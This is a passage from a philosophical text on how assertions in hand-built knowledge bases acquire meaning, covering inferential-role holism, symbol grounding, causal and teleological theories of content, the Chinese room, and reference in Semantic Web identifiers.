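Holism is the view that a symbol's meaning depends on its role in the whole web of inference. Adding "Fido chases postmen" to the store gives Fido a new role. It also gives new roles to Dog and Mammal, which now apply to something that chases postmen. If holism is right, all three symbols change their meanings. In a store that people edit as often as Wikidata, hardly any item would keep its meaning for long.

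Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore argued that holism has the absurd consequences that no two people would ever share a belief and nobody could contradict anyone. The second consequence is especially awkward for knowledge bases. On this view, if one editor enters Dog(Fido) and another enters ¬Dog(Fido), the new entry changes the role, and therefore the meaning, of Dog, so the second editor hasn't denied what the first one asserted. A truth maintenance system's report of a contradiction would then be false.

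Rapaport accepts that full meanings change all the time but denies that this does much harm. He suggests treating the role of an expression E as the set CR(E) of all nodes that lead to E's node or that it leads to. When Cassie hears a new sentence containing E, the role changes to CR(E) ∪ S, where S is the set of newly connected nodes. But as the network grows, some of its contents prove more central and stable than others, rather like a dictionary definition. People rely on this core when they talk to each other, instead of recalling everything they know about dogs whenever somebody mentions one. When their cores differ, they can usually resolve the difference. Rapaport imagines using "punt" with somebody who knows more about football, discovering that they understood it differently, and adopting the other person's meaning.

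This is a sensible description of how people cope, and it suits a knowledge base, where adding a fact about postmen leaves "Every dog is a mammal" unchanged. But it is hard to say which assertions belong to the core. Cyc's distinction between exceptionless and default truths doesn't identify them. "Every dog born in 1900 is dead" has no exceptions, but it isn't part of what "dog" means, whereas "Dogs have four legs" is only a default and would be in many people's definition. Records of which conclusions depend on which assertions could give a rough measure of how central an assertion is, since removing "Every dog is a mammal" would cancel far more conclusions than removing a fact about Fido's collar. Centrality would still be a matter of degree, and the measure would depend on which queries users had happened to ask.

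Fodor and Lepore also raised an objection about phrases. The meaning of "brown cow" should come from the meanings of "brown" and "cow", but somebody may believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing this of brown things or cows in general. The role of the phrase would then include an inference to danger that neither word supplies. Rapaport replies that the role of "cow" includes every belief about cows, including brown ones, so it already contains that inference. He allows that the objection may succeed against theories that count only inferences, and for that reason prefers a broader notion of conceptual role. His reply preserves the principle that a phrase gets its meaning from its words, but makes the role of each word even larger. On this account, an engineer who copied the symbol Brown into a new knowledge base about house paint, without the statements about cows, would change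 the symbol's meaning.

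## The view that meaning needs contact with the world

No list of inferences can settle whether the name Fido stands for the dog or the cat, because the same sentences stay true if we swap the two animals and reinterpret the predicates to match. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists conclude that inference alone does not give symbols meaning. On their view, Dog(Fido) is about an animal only if something connects the symbols to the animal without relying on an interpreter. They call this connection grounding, and they disagree about what it consists of.

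### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a symbol system could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He defined a symbol system as a set of tokens with arbitrary shapes and explicit rules for combining them by shape alone, all of which can be systematically interpreted. The Fido store and its engine fit this definition. A thermostat doesn't, because the rule it follows isn't written anywhere inside it.

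Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that has only Chinese definitions. Looking up a word leads only to more Chinese characters. He thought this would be difficult for someone who already spoke another language and impossible for someone with no first language. Deciphering an ancient script resembles the difficult case, and people manage it by using a language they know and their experience of the world. People could recover the names of Cyc's terms after a renaming for the same reason. A program that has only symbols is more like the learner with no first language.

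The Fido store works like a very short dictionary. Looking up Dog leads to Mammal, and looking up Mammal leads only back to Dog and Cat. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends Harnad's point to all of first-order logic, the notation used to write Dog(Fido).

On this view, enlarging a knowledge base only makes it a longer dictionary. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with the language model GPT, Harnad considers a "super-dictionary" that can extend its definitions as far as anyone likes. One could still define all its words from a much smaller set, and he bets that this set would be about as large as the one needed for an ordinary dictionary. He calls the super-dictionary an "ungrounded database" because nothing in it would give the words in that set their meaning, so it would be useful only to people who had already learned enough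 of the words in some other way.

Harnad's own solution starts with perception. A system that sees horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on its sensors and uses them to judge how alike two views are. It then learns which features distinguish horses from the things it might confuse them with, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. If it has learned "stripes" in the same way, somebody can teach it "zebra" by telling it that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The new word is grounded through the words that define it, so the system can recognise the first zebra it meets.

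One-way rules like those in the Fido store pass on less meaning. Rule 3 states that every dog is a mammal, but not which other animals are. A system that could recognise dogs and cats would have some examples of mammals but still couldn't tell whether a whale is one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that Harnad's solution only connects one kind of representation with another. They imagine brain implants that record everything people perceive and do throughout their lives, and a neural network that learns from millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. The network's words would be richly connected to sights and sounds, but this wouldn't explain how any of its states came to be about dogs. They add that linking words to a knowledge base doesn't help either, because somebody would then have to explain what its entries mean. Cojocariu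 (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the corresponding problem for language models remains unsolved, but agrees that only a link to things in the world is relevant to it.

Harnad could accept much of this. He wrote that an internal image doesn't mean a horse any more than a camera's image does, and that its connection to horses is purely causal. But most causal connections have nothing to do with meaning, so his solution needs an account of which ones matter for meaning.

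### Two ways to enter the same assertion

The philosophers Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan each proposed such an account. Their accounts are easiest to compare by considering two ways Dog(Fido) could get into a knowledge base.

Suppose an animal shelter has a knowledge base. In one version, a curator types Dog(Fido) after reading a form that Fido's previous owner filled in. In the other, a robot with a camera patrols the kennels, classifies an animal as a dog, reads the name on the tag, and adds Dog(Fido). In both versions, a feeding program reads the knowledge base and puts dog food in Fido's bowl.

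### Dretske's information

Dretske's account begins with the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. As Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain, he defined this in terms of probability. A state s carries the information that p if and only if

P(p | s) = 1,

provided that certain background conditions hold.

The causes of the typed entry include Fido, his owner, the form and the curator. Owners sometimes lie and curators sometimes misread forms, so an animal with such an entry is not certain to be a dog. Strictly, the typed entry therefore doesn't carry the information that Fido is a dog, even if he is one. The robot's entry has a shorter causal history, but it doesn't carry that information either if anything other than a dog can set off the recognition program in these kennels.

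Some philosophers require only that the state make p more probable. If 60% of the shelter's animals are dogs and 99% of its Dog entries are correct, a Dog entry raises the probability that the animal is a dog from 0.6 to 0.99. Both definitions depend on reliability, and a careful curator may be more reliable than a cheap camera.

Carrying information can't be the same as meaning, however, because a state can carry information that isn't part of its meaning. Every dog is a mammal, so a state that makes it certain that Fido is a dog also makes it certain that he is a mammal. Dog(Fido) would carry both pieces of information, although it means only that he is a dog. The strict definition also makes error impossible, since a state can't carry the information that p when p is false.

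Dretske dealt with error by tying what a state represents to the information it carried at the end of a learning period. Suppose the robot's trainers correct it until only dogs make it write Dog. The symbol's function is then to indicate dogs. If the robot later writes Dog(Rex) for a wolf called Rex, the entry is false.

The typed entry has no clear learning period, because the builders intended Dog to stand for dogs from the start. The months in which staff checked entries against the animals in the kennels could count as one, but it was the staff who learned during those months.

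Even for the robot, it is unclear why the end of training should fix what the symbol means. If a wolf had appeared during training, the robot might have written Dog for it too. Perhaps the symbol meant "dog or wolf" all along, in which case the entry about Rex was true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces Fodor's answer to his book *Psychosemantics* (1987), and a refined version to a book of 1990. His idea was that errors depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on errors. Wolves make the robot write Dog because they look like dogs, so two things are true of it:

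- If dogs didn't make the robot write Dog, wolves wouldn't either.
- If wolves didn't make the robot write Dog, dogs still would.

Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. Roughly, a symbol means "dog" if dogs cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. The entry about Rex is therefore false. The theory doesn't require a learning period, or require the entry to have a purpose.

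The typed entry seems to pass as well. Suppose Fido is a wolf, but his owner lied and wrote "dog" on the form. The lie led to a Dog entry only because people write "dog" for dogs and curators type Dog when they read that word. If dogs no longer led to Dog entries by this route, the lie wouldn't lead to one either, but if everybody stopped lying, dogs would still lead to Dog entries. So Dog means dog, and the entry about Fido is false.

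But dogs aren't the only regular cause of the symbol, since every typed entry also comes from keystrokes in an editing window. If those keystrokes stopped producing the symbol, dogs would stop producing it too, but the keystrokes would still produce it if dogs no longer led anyone to type anything. The link between dogs and the symbol therefore depends on the link between keystrokes and the symbol, and not the reverse, which suggests that Dog means that somebody typed "Dog".

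Critics raised a similar problem about people, whose thoughts about dogs depend on what happens at their eyes and ears. Fodor replied that dogs can affect the senses in endlessly many ways, so the thought can't be about any single kind of stimulation. This reply works fairly well for the robot, since many different images can make it write Dog, but it is much weaker for a store with one editing window.

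Fodor also stated his theory for the symbols in an individual thinker's mind, as *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* points out. It argues that the one-way dependence has to hold in actual cases, and that Fodor can't consider only hypothetical cases that satisfy his conditions. In the typed case, the dependence runs through the minds of the owner and the curator, who already mean dog by "dog". So it may be their mental symbols, not the symbol in the store, that meet Fodor's conditions.

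### Millikan's proper functions

Millikan starts from a symbol's function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) holds that a thing's function depends on its history. Roughly, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why this heart exists. A thing can also get a function from whatever produced or used it. In an example from *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a screwdriver can get the function of driving one particular screw from its user's intention.

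A thing can have a function that it can't perform. A broken can opener is still for opening cans. Similarly, the stored statement Dog(Fido) can have the function of recording that Fido is a dog even when Fido is a wolf.

Millikan distinguishes the producer of a sign from its consumer, the mechanism that responds to it. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. When one monkey gives the eagle call, the others look up or take cover, which is appropriate if an eagle is nearby. *Teleosemantics* (2016), a chapter by the philosopher David Papineau, holds that the consumers' behaviour determines what would make the call true. On this view, if a falling branch startles a monkey into giving the eagle call, the call is still about an eagle, and it is false.

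At the shelter, the consumer is the feeding program, whose purpose is to give each animal suitable food. When it reads Dog(Fido), it puts out dog food, which is suitable if Fido is a dog. The entry therefore has the same truth condition, that Fido is a dog, whether the curator typed it or the robot wrote it. The keystrokes are no longer a candidate for what the symbol means, because they don't explain why dog food suits Fido. If Fido were a cat, the entry would be false and he would get the wrong food.

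This makes Millikan's theory the most favourable of the three to hand-built stores, but the meaning it assigns to a statement depends on what the consumer does. Dog food might suit a wolf as well, so the feeding program alone gives little reason to think that Dog means dog rather than "dog or wolf". A program that issued dog licences would need to distinguish dogs from wolves, while one that charged a fee for every mammal wouldn't even need to distinguish dogs from cats. Wikidata's editors often can't know which programs will read a statement. One could appeal to the editors' intentions, since intentions can also give things derived functions, but then the meaning would depend on the editors again.

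On this view, functions depend on history, so an unused backup of the store keeps its functions because somebody copied it from entries that had proved useful. If an accident produced a disk with exactly the same pattern, its entries would have no functions and so would mean nothing, even though the inferential connections among them would be identical. Millikan accepts the parallel result for people. If a molecule-for-molecule double of someone formed by chance, its heart would not have the function of pumping blood. She acknowledges that many people find this wrong, and compares the double's apparent heart to fool's gold. The result is easier to accept for the disk, since anyone who found a sentence about Fido in random noise would probably call it a coincidence before checking whether it was true.

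None of the three theories has won general acceptance. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about this kind of theory, reports a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers, where Fodor taught, maintained that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post itself credits the theories with important progress. Coelho Mollo and Millière see broad agreement on the main ingredients: a state must correlate causally with things in the world, the system must use that correlation, and a history of learning or selection must give the state a function, so that it can go wrong. Each ingredient can be checked separately in a particular system.

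### Shakey's loop

The shelter robot is imaginary, but between 1966 and 1972 researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed a real robot, Shakey, that used a store of logical assertions. Shakey had wheels, a television camera, a range finder, bump detectors and a radio link to a computer, and it pushed physical boxes through doorways. At around the same time, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU at MIT moved blocks in response to English commands, but its blocks existed only inside the computer.

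Suppose Shakey is in room R1, a box is in room R2, and door D1 connects the rooms. Somebody wants the box in R1. In simplified form, the system works as follows:

1. The goal enters the system as a formula, INROOM(BOX1, R1).
2. The planning program, STRIPS, tries to prove this formula from the stored model of the world. It can't, because the model places the box in R2.
3. STRIPS looks for an action that would make the formula true. For each action, it has a list of what must hold beforehand, which assertions the action makes false and which it makes true. Pushing the box through D1 would achieve the goal, but Shakey must first be in R2. The plan is therefore to go through D1 and then push the box back through it.
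4. An execution program carries out the plan by calling routines that turn the wheels.
5. Once Shakey has gone through the door, the system deletes INROOM(ROBOT, R1) from the model and adds INROOM(ROBOT, R2). It also estimates the robot's exact position from the movement of the wheels. This estimate gets worse with distance, so when the likely error becomes too large, Shakey uses the camera to find a known landmark and the system corrects the stored position.
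6. The execution program compares the updated model with the plan. It then continues, repeats a step or calls for a new plan.

If someone moves the box after Shakey has located it, the stored position becomes false, and all three theories can explain why. On Dretske's account, entries of this kind acquired the function of indicating where boxes are. On Fodor's, wrong positions get into the model only because the system can record right ones. On Millikan's, the pushing routine works only if the box is where the model places it.

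But researchers typed in much of Shakey's model, including the layout of the rooms, so an assertion such as CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) might never have depended on the camera. Shakey still used it to get through the doorway, and would have run into a wall if the assertion had been badly wrong. By Millikan's standard, this typed entry is more plausibly about the world than a camera's entry in a log nobody reads. So whether an entry was typed or sensed matters less than it first seems, at least once a system acts on what it stores.

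### Numbers, ownership and hearsay

Many entries in a large store have no obvious cause to track. The number 7, for example, doesn't reflect light, set off sensors or make anyone type "7 is prime". Dretske's definition doesn't help here, because 7 couldn't fail to be prime, so the probability that it is prime is 1 given any state. Even the entry Dog(Fido) therefore carries the information that 7 is prime. Fodor's theory has trouble because it requires that whatever a symbol means be able to cause the symbol.

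Millikan's theory does better with some of these entries. A program that generates encryption keys may work properly only if certain numbers are prime, so it can be the consumer of an entry about them. The theory's implications for a theorem that nobody applies are less clear. Unicorns can't cause anything either, but they are easier to handle than numbers because one can define a unicorn as a horse with a horn, much as Harnad defined a zebra as a horse with stripes.

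The symbols ∀ and →, like the word "and", fit an inferential-role theory well, so someone could explain logical symbols by their inferential roles and the symbol Dog by contact with dogs. This compromise is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that every meaningful symbol needs its own contact with the world.

Scale is another problem, because a camera system that recognised 1,000 kinds of object would directly ground less than 0.1% of Cyc's roughly 1.5 million terms. Terms for ownership or the year 2016 would have to be grounded through links to other terms. Such links help a little. If Dog and Cat are grounded, nobody can interpret Fido as the name of a cat while keeping Dog(Fido) true. But somebody could still interpret Fido as the name of another dog, unless something also connects the name to the right animal. Neither the camera system nor these links would do much to ground Cyc's rule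 that a person who owns something owns its physical parts.

The best reason not to reject typed entries altogether is that people also learn from testimony. A belief that Krakatoa erupted in 1883 isn't meaningless just because it came from a book. In discussing language models, Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that text carries information about the world because its writers interacted with it.

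Harnad's dictionary example suggests a reply. Someone who reads about Krakatoa can understand the new statement because they have already encountered mountains, smoke and loud noises. A reader with no first language would learn nothing from the same page, and neither would a store with only typed entries. This is a strong argument against the claim that such a store understands what it contains. It is a weaker argument that the entries aren't about anything, because there is still a causal route from Fido to Dog(Fido), and the feeding program still works properly only if the entry is right. It is still disputed whether a route through an owner and a curator gives the entry content of its own or only passes on theirs.

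## The view that the meaning is borrowed from the people who built and use the store

The curator who typed Dog(Fido) at the animal shelter already knew what dogs were, and so did the owner who filled in the form. On one view, the entry is about a dog only because these people meant it that way. Philosophers call such content derived, while original content is content a state has without getting it from anyone or anything else. John Haugeland discussed this distinction, and *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) illustrates it with an encyclopedia.

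An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for other people to use. Suppose somebody copies it into a computer and turns the index into a program that answers typed questions. The program has no purposes except the ones its makers gave it, so its answers seem to have the same kind of meaning as the printed articles, even though new users might think they were corresponding with a person. Dennett calls this line of thought persuasive but not really an argument.

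People who accept this view can still disagree about what it implies for knowledge bases. Sceptics say that nothing in the store is really about dogs, and that only its readers' thoughts are. Others reply that a borrowed meaning is still a real one, and that people borrow the meanings of most of their own words too.

### The Chinese room

The sceptics' best-known argument comes from *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). Its first target was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who had written programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most readers would say he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because their small hand-built store contained a "script", a representation of the sort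 of thing people know about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching characters by their shapes and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. With enough practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it answers questions about stories, Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the stories either.

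A clerk who had never heard of dogs could do the same with the renamed Fido store, deriving G3(a) from G1(a) and the third line.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle's wider target was functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays. If he is right, a stored sentence could play every role a program can give it without being a belief.

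Searle presented the argument at several universities and collected replies. The systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised all of this and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

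Some defenders say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He thought the only reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding was that it had the right inputs, outputs and program. By that standard, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as a program that processes information.

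Searle's answer assumes that no part of a person can understand something that the person doesn't, which isn't obvious. Parts of people can do things that the whole person doesn't. For example, the visual system of one of Julesz's viewers measures a displacement of dots that the viewer knows nothing about. But this only shows that the systems reply could be true. Its defenders still need some evidence of understanding besides correct answers.

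The robot reply, which came from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle pointed out that this already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's work. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. If he took the place of Shakey's computer, he could update the position of a box without knowing that there was a box.

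Anyone who thinks that symbols get their content from causal connections will find this answer irrelevant, because on their view the person shuffling the symbols needn't know what they are about. Searle would say that such connections alone don't give the robot any beliefs. Both could be right, because the symbols could have content without the robot believing anything.

The same distinction weakens one of Searle's conclusions. He wrote that the symbols in a computer "don't symbolize anything", and that any meaning they appear to have is in the minds of programmers and users. But when he passes the Chinese for "No, he didn't eat it" out of the room, the people outside can read the answer and check it against the story. The answer has meaning even though he can't read it, just as a printed page of Chinese does when the printer can't read it. The thought experiment depends on this, because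 otherwise nobody outside could mistake his answers for a native speaker's. So the Chinese room is a good argument against saying that Cyc understands "dog", but it gives no reason to deny that Cyc's assertions have at least the content of sentences in a book.

### Dennett's vending machine

Dennett accepts that artifacts have only derived content, but denies that this makes them different from people. His example is an American drinks machine with a device that accepts quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a physical state that Dennett calls Q. A metal slug can sometimes do the same, and then we say that the device has made a mistake. The device is a quarter detector, rather than a detector of quarters and slugs, only because of what its makers and owners want from it.

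Dennett then imagines somebody shipping the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 were struck in American mints from the same stock as quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish the two. Both coins put the machine into the same physical state, but in Panama that state is correct when the coin is a quarter-balboa and an error when it is an American quarter. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, he thinks its first acceptance of one is already correct. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until somebody puts the machine to use.

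The same thing could happen to a knowledge base. The renamed Fido store fits a borrower and a bank as well as it fits a dog and a cat. If a bank adopted the shelter's file to record a loan, G1(a) would mean that a certain customer is a borrower, even though the file's text had not changed. Its truth would no longer depend on whether Fido was really a wolf.

According to Dennett, Jerry Fodor dismissed the vending machine as irrelevant when they discussed it, because he thought Searle was right about artifacts. This is awkward for anyone who relies on Fodor to argue that a knowledge base has beliefs. Fodor thought stored sentences explain human belief, but he didn't think sentences in an artifact have content the way human thoughts do.

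Dennett's argument about people begins with someone who wants to see the year 2401 and must sleep in a capsule until then. To protect the capsule, the sleeper builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger, and cooperate or compete with other robots. It makes its own plans, some of which the sleeper would have disliked. If artifacts can have only derived content, then this robot's content is derived, however well it plans and talks. But on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, natural selection designed people as machines for preserving their genes, much as the robot is a machine for preserving the sleeper, so human content would be derived too.

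Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that genes don't mean anything, so people have no meaning to borrow from them. He answers that natural selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without anything representing the reason. As in Millikan's theory, a history of selection can give something a function that no designer ever had in mind.

If that is enough for people, sceptics have to explain why a history that includes human designers should count for less. Fred Dretske offered one explanation when he told Dennett that an artifact might acquire original content by learning, but couldn't have it at the moment it was made. On that account, a hand-built knowledge base has a weaker claim to original content than almost any other AI system, because its builders supply its contents ready-made.

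Dennett also concludes that where two interpretations fit something's history and use equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. Many people find this hard to accept about their own thoughts, such as a thought of a dog, but it is easier to accept about a file being moved from an animal shelter to a bank. The argument doesn't make the file and the thought alike in other respects either, because the robot has to get things right to keep going, while the automated encyclopedia only answers questions.

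### Reference by deference

The friendlier version of the view starts from how people use names. Saul Kripke, in lectures published as *Naming and Necessity* (1980), described a baby whose parents name it and use the name with their friends, who pass it on to others. Somebody who overhears the name "Feynman" in a market can use it to talk about Richard Feynman, even if all they know is that he was a famous physicist, which is true of many other people.

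This is possible because a chain of uses leads back to the man himself. Each person who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. In Kripke's counterexample, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, which starts a new chain. Speakers needn't know how their chain began, and almost everything they believe about the person named could be false.

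Hilary Putnam made a related point about general words, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people who can't tell a wolf from a large dog can still use "wolf" to talk about wolves, because they defer to people in their community who can tell the difference. Tyler Burge applied this to the word "arthritis", which doctors use for a condition of the joints. A patient who complains of arthritis in the thigh has said something false, even if they have always used the word that way.

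Chains of use give an answer to the problem of the cat called Fido, where no list of inferences could settle which animal the name stood for. A family named a puppy Fido, wrote the name on a form, and gave it to a curator who meant to record facts about the same animal. The name in the store therefore stands for that puppy. If zoologists would classify Fido as a wolf, Dog(Fido) is false, whatever the curator believes.

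However, Kripke's chain requires intentions at every link, and a database has no intentions. One can reply that the curator is the last link and that the entry is a written use of the name, like "Fido" in a letter. That covers the statements people type, but it is less clear what to say about statements a program creates by itself.

### Cappelen and Dever's proposal

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) try to extend these theories to AI. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that scores loan applicants. It gives an applicant called Lucie a very poor score of 550, and the bank turns her down. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her credit. Nobody can tell by inspecting the network's roughly 150,000 connections. Cappelen and Dever compare this to studying the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is worth a dollar. They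 think history and social practice explain both the number's meaning and the bill's value.

Theories like Kripke's can't apply to SmartCredit as they stand, because the network never points at anything or intends to use a word as others do. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more general pattern that people and machines might share. They propose the following for the statement that Lucie is high risk:

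- The output concerns high risk because programmers labelled thousands of past cases "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusted the network until its outputs matched the labels.
- It concerns Lucie because she is the main source of the information in the file that the network is processing. Here they follow the philosopher Gareth Evans, for whom a file can be about somebody even if some of its contents are false.
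- It ascribes high risk to Lucie because part of the system has the function of producing judgements that guide action.

Each part leaves choices open. Suppose a programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk". The output might then mean "high risk", as the programmer intended, or "high risk or one of these three people", which fits all the labelled cases. To choose between such readings, Cappelen and Dever suggest preferring the theory that gives the people who interpret the system the most knowledge. They adapt this from Timothy Williamson, who proposed maximising the knowledge of the speaker being interpreted. In Williamson's example, Alex believes he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and decides that she has three traits, none of which she has. A stranger in New Zealand has all three. When Alex says "she", he still means Bea, because looking at her gives him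 knowledge of her, if only that she is in front of him.

Cappelen and Dever had neural networks in mind and think ordinary programs present less of a problem. If a program tries every possible divisor of 5009, finds none and prints that 5009 is prime, its calculation helps explain why the output means that. An inference engine does no comparable test of whether Fido is a dog, so their approach is useful for hand-built stores too. In one way it works better there. The builders use the symbol Dog themselves and often write down what they intend by it, so nobody has to work out its meaning from labelled examples. If curators mistake three wolves for dogs, we have good reason to say that Dog still means dog and that three entries are wrong.

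Evans's idea also raises the question of what an item in a store refers to after years of editing. He imagined a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Much later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first the name still refers to the youth, but as the villagers learn more about the newcomer, it gradually comes to refer to him. Similarly, an editor might create a database item for a minor painter, and later editors might add forty facts about a better-known painter with the same name. If the item's origin determines what it is about, those forty statements are false. If the main source of its information determines this, the forty may be true, and the few original statements are false. An editor who finds the mix-up has to choose which painter keeps the identifier, and may reasonably care more about what other databases have used it for than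 about either theory.

Cappelen and Dever describe their proposal as schematic and don't claim to have refuted the sceptic, a programmer they call Alfred. What counts as the main source of a file, for instance, depends partly on what its interpreters care about. Searle could say that this puts the meaning back in the interpreters' minds.

They also mention a rival view on which AI outputs have no content and are merely evidence. A well-trained detector's signal is a reason to believe there is a stop sign ahead, much as smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire. This view is reasonable for a detector but suits a hand-built store less well. A typed entry is evidence that Fido is a dog mainly because somebody used it to record that he is. A reader who didn't know what the curator meant by Dog(Fido) couldn't tell what it was evidence for.

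Even if the proposal succeeds, it gives the stored statements content but doesn't show that the system believes them. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Scott Soames, who holds that we can represent an object as red without being committed to the claim that it is red, for example when we imagine it. Another philosopher, Peter Hanks, thinks that ascribing a property to something already involves commitment. Cappelen and Dever tentatively work with Soames's view and leave it to others to say what would make an AI system committed to its outputs.

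### What a web identifier names

Wikidata's editors connected the arbitrary string Q303 to Elvis Presley by giving the item a label and a description, adding statements, and citing sources whose authors were already writing about him. If a vandal changed the label to "potato", the item would still be about Presley, because other editors would treat the change as damage and reverse it.

Wikidata's identifiers also work as web addresses, so they are URIs (uniform resource identifiers). The Semantic Web, a project to publish data that programs can combine, uses URIs to name people, places and anything else. In June 2007, members of the project's mailing list argued about what gives a URI its meaning. Berners-Lee (2007), the inventor of the Web, maintained that a URI, unlike a word, has an owner, who decides what it stands for. The World Wide Web Consortium owned a URI for him and had let him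 decide what it stood for, so he said anyone who used it for something else was making an error. Another member, John Black, had compared naming to a dance, in which speaker and hearer have to keep coordinating. Berners-Lee answered that URIs were designed to work differently, because the Semantic Web was an engineered system.

Patrick Hayes had earlier hoped that denser theories would narrow down what symbols mean. In *Re: What if an URI also is a URL* (Hayes, 2007), he and Berners-Lee argued about how an owner could tell anyone what a URI stands for. Berners-Lee offered the data published under his own URI, which included his office address, telephone number, and latitude and longitude. A person could see that the data described a human being, and a program that stored people and cars as distinct classes could report an error if somebody used the URI for a car. Hayes agreed that this ruled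 out some things the URI might stand for, but said that no finite set of statements could attach it to Berners-Lee himself.

Hayes added that the remaining ambiguities cause trouble in practice. Some medical databases rely on a distinction between things that persist through time and things that happen, and the published data didn't show which of these Berners-Lee was. Hayes also thought that the way people use a name could change its meaning from the one its owner intended, and said this had already happened to a standard identifier for the author of a document. Berners-Lee compared such worries to worrying that, because of quantum physics, a coffee mug might turn up a foot to the right. He thought that enough discussion would make the chance of a serious misunderstanding too small for engineers to care about. Hayes replied that much of the discussion hadn't happened yet, and that names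 can work well without being precise.

Hayes and Halpin (2008), in *In Defense of Ambiguity*, trace part of the confusion to two relations between a name and a thing. A name gives access to a thing if it provides a causal path to it, as a web address does to a page. A name refers to a thing if people use the name to talk about it. A URI can refer to the Eiffel Tower, but it can give access to at most a page about the tower. The Web's technical design determines what a URI gives access to, but not what it refers to.

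Hayes and Halpin also deny that Kripke's theory supports the owner's authority. Registering a domain name is a little like a baptism, but the owner still has to tell other people what the URI names, usually with a description, and descriptions can be misunderstood. They repeat Evans's example of Marco Polo, who mistook "Madagascar", a name for part of the African mainland, for the name of an island.

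This objection confuses what fixes a name's reference with how people find out what the name refers to. On Kripke's account, descriptions needn't identify a unique thing, because a user who intends to follow the owner refers to whatever the owner refers to. A stranger could use Berners-Lee's URI to refer to him after reading only the telephone number. The objection is stronger where the owner's intention is vague. Hayes and Halpin point out that "Paris" may mean the central districts or the whole metropolitan area, and somebody who creates a URI for Paris may never have considered which.

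### When two identifiers name the same thing

This kind of vagueness matters most when people connect databases. An identity link is used to mark two identifiers as standing for the same thing. If a = b, whatever is true of a is true of b, so an engine can copy every statement about one to the other. If somebody links the shelter's Fido to a vet's record of another dog called Fido, who has diabetes, the engine will infer that the shelter's Fido has diabetes. Berners-Lee's check for conflicting classes won't catch this error, because both are dogs.

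One bad link can produce many false identities, because if a = b and b = c, then a = c. Suppose the identifiers for the first dog in four databases are correctly linked to each other, and so are the identifiers for the second dog in five other databases. One mistaken link between the two groups implies 4 × 5 = 20 false identities, 19 of which nobody entered.

Two databases can each be correct and still produce an error when somebody links them. One may use its identifier for the central districts of Paris, and the other for the metropolitan area. Each can have the right population figure, but linking the identifiers as the same place would give both places two populations. Somebody who compared only the labels and a few facts could add such a link, because both items are called "Paris" and are in France. The link would be wrong because each identifier borrows its reference from the people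 who use it, and the two groups use theirs for different areas.

### Whose beliefs the entries express

Even if an entry in a shared store borrows its content from curators, it doesn't necessarily express their beliefs. A diary does express its writer's beliefs, at least on the day they write it. But the curator who typed Dog(Fido) may since have left the shelter, forgotten the dog, or come to believe that Fido is a wolf, and the entry still means what it did before. When editors disagree and one side gives way, the losing editors don't necessarily change their minds. And somebody who records a discredited date of death in order to mark it as wrong never believed it, although they had to use the person's name and the date with their ordinary meanings.

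Kripke's account helps explain why content survives all this. To pass on a name, someone has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, but they needn't believe what that person said about that thing. A court stenographer who types "The defendant was at home" refers to the defendant and his home without taking a view on where he was.

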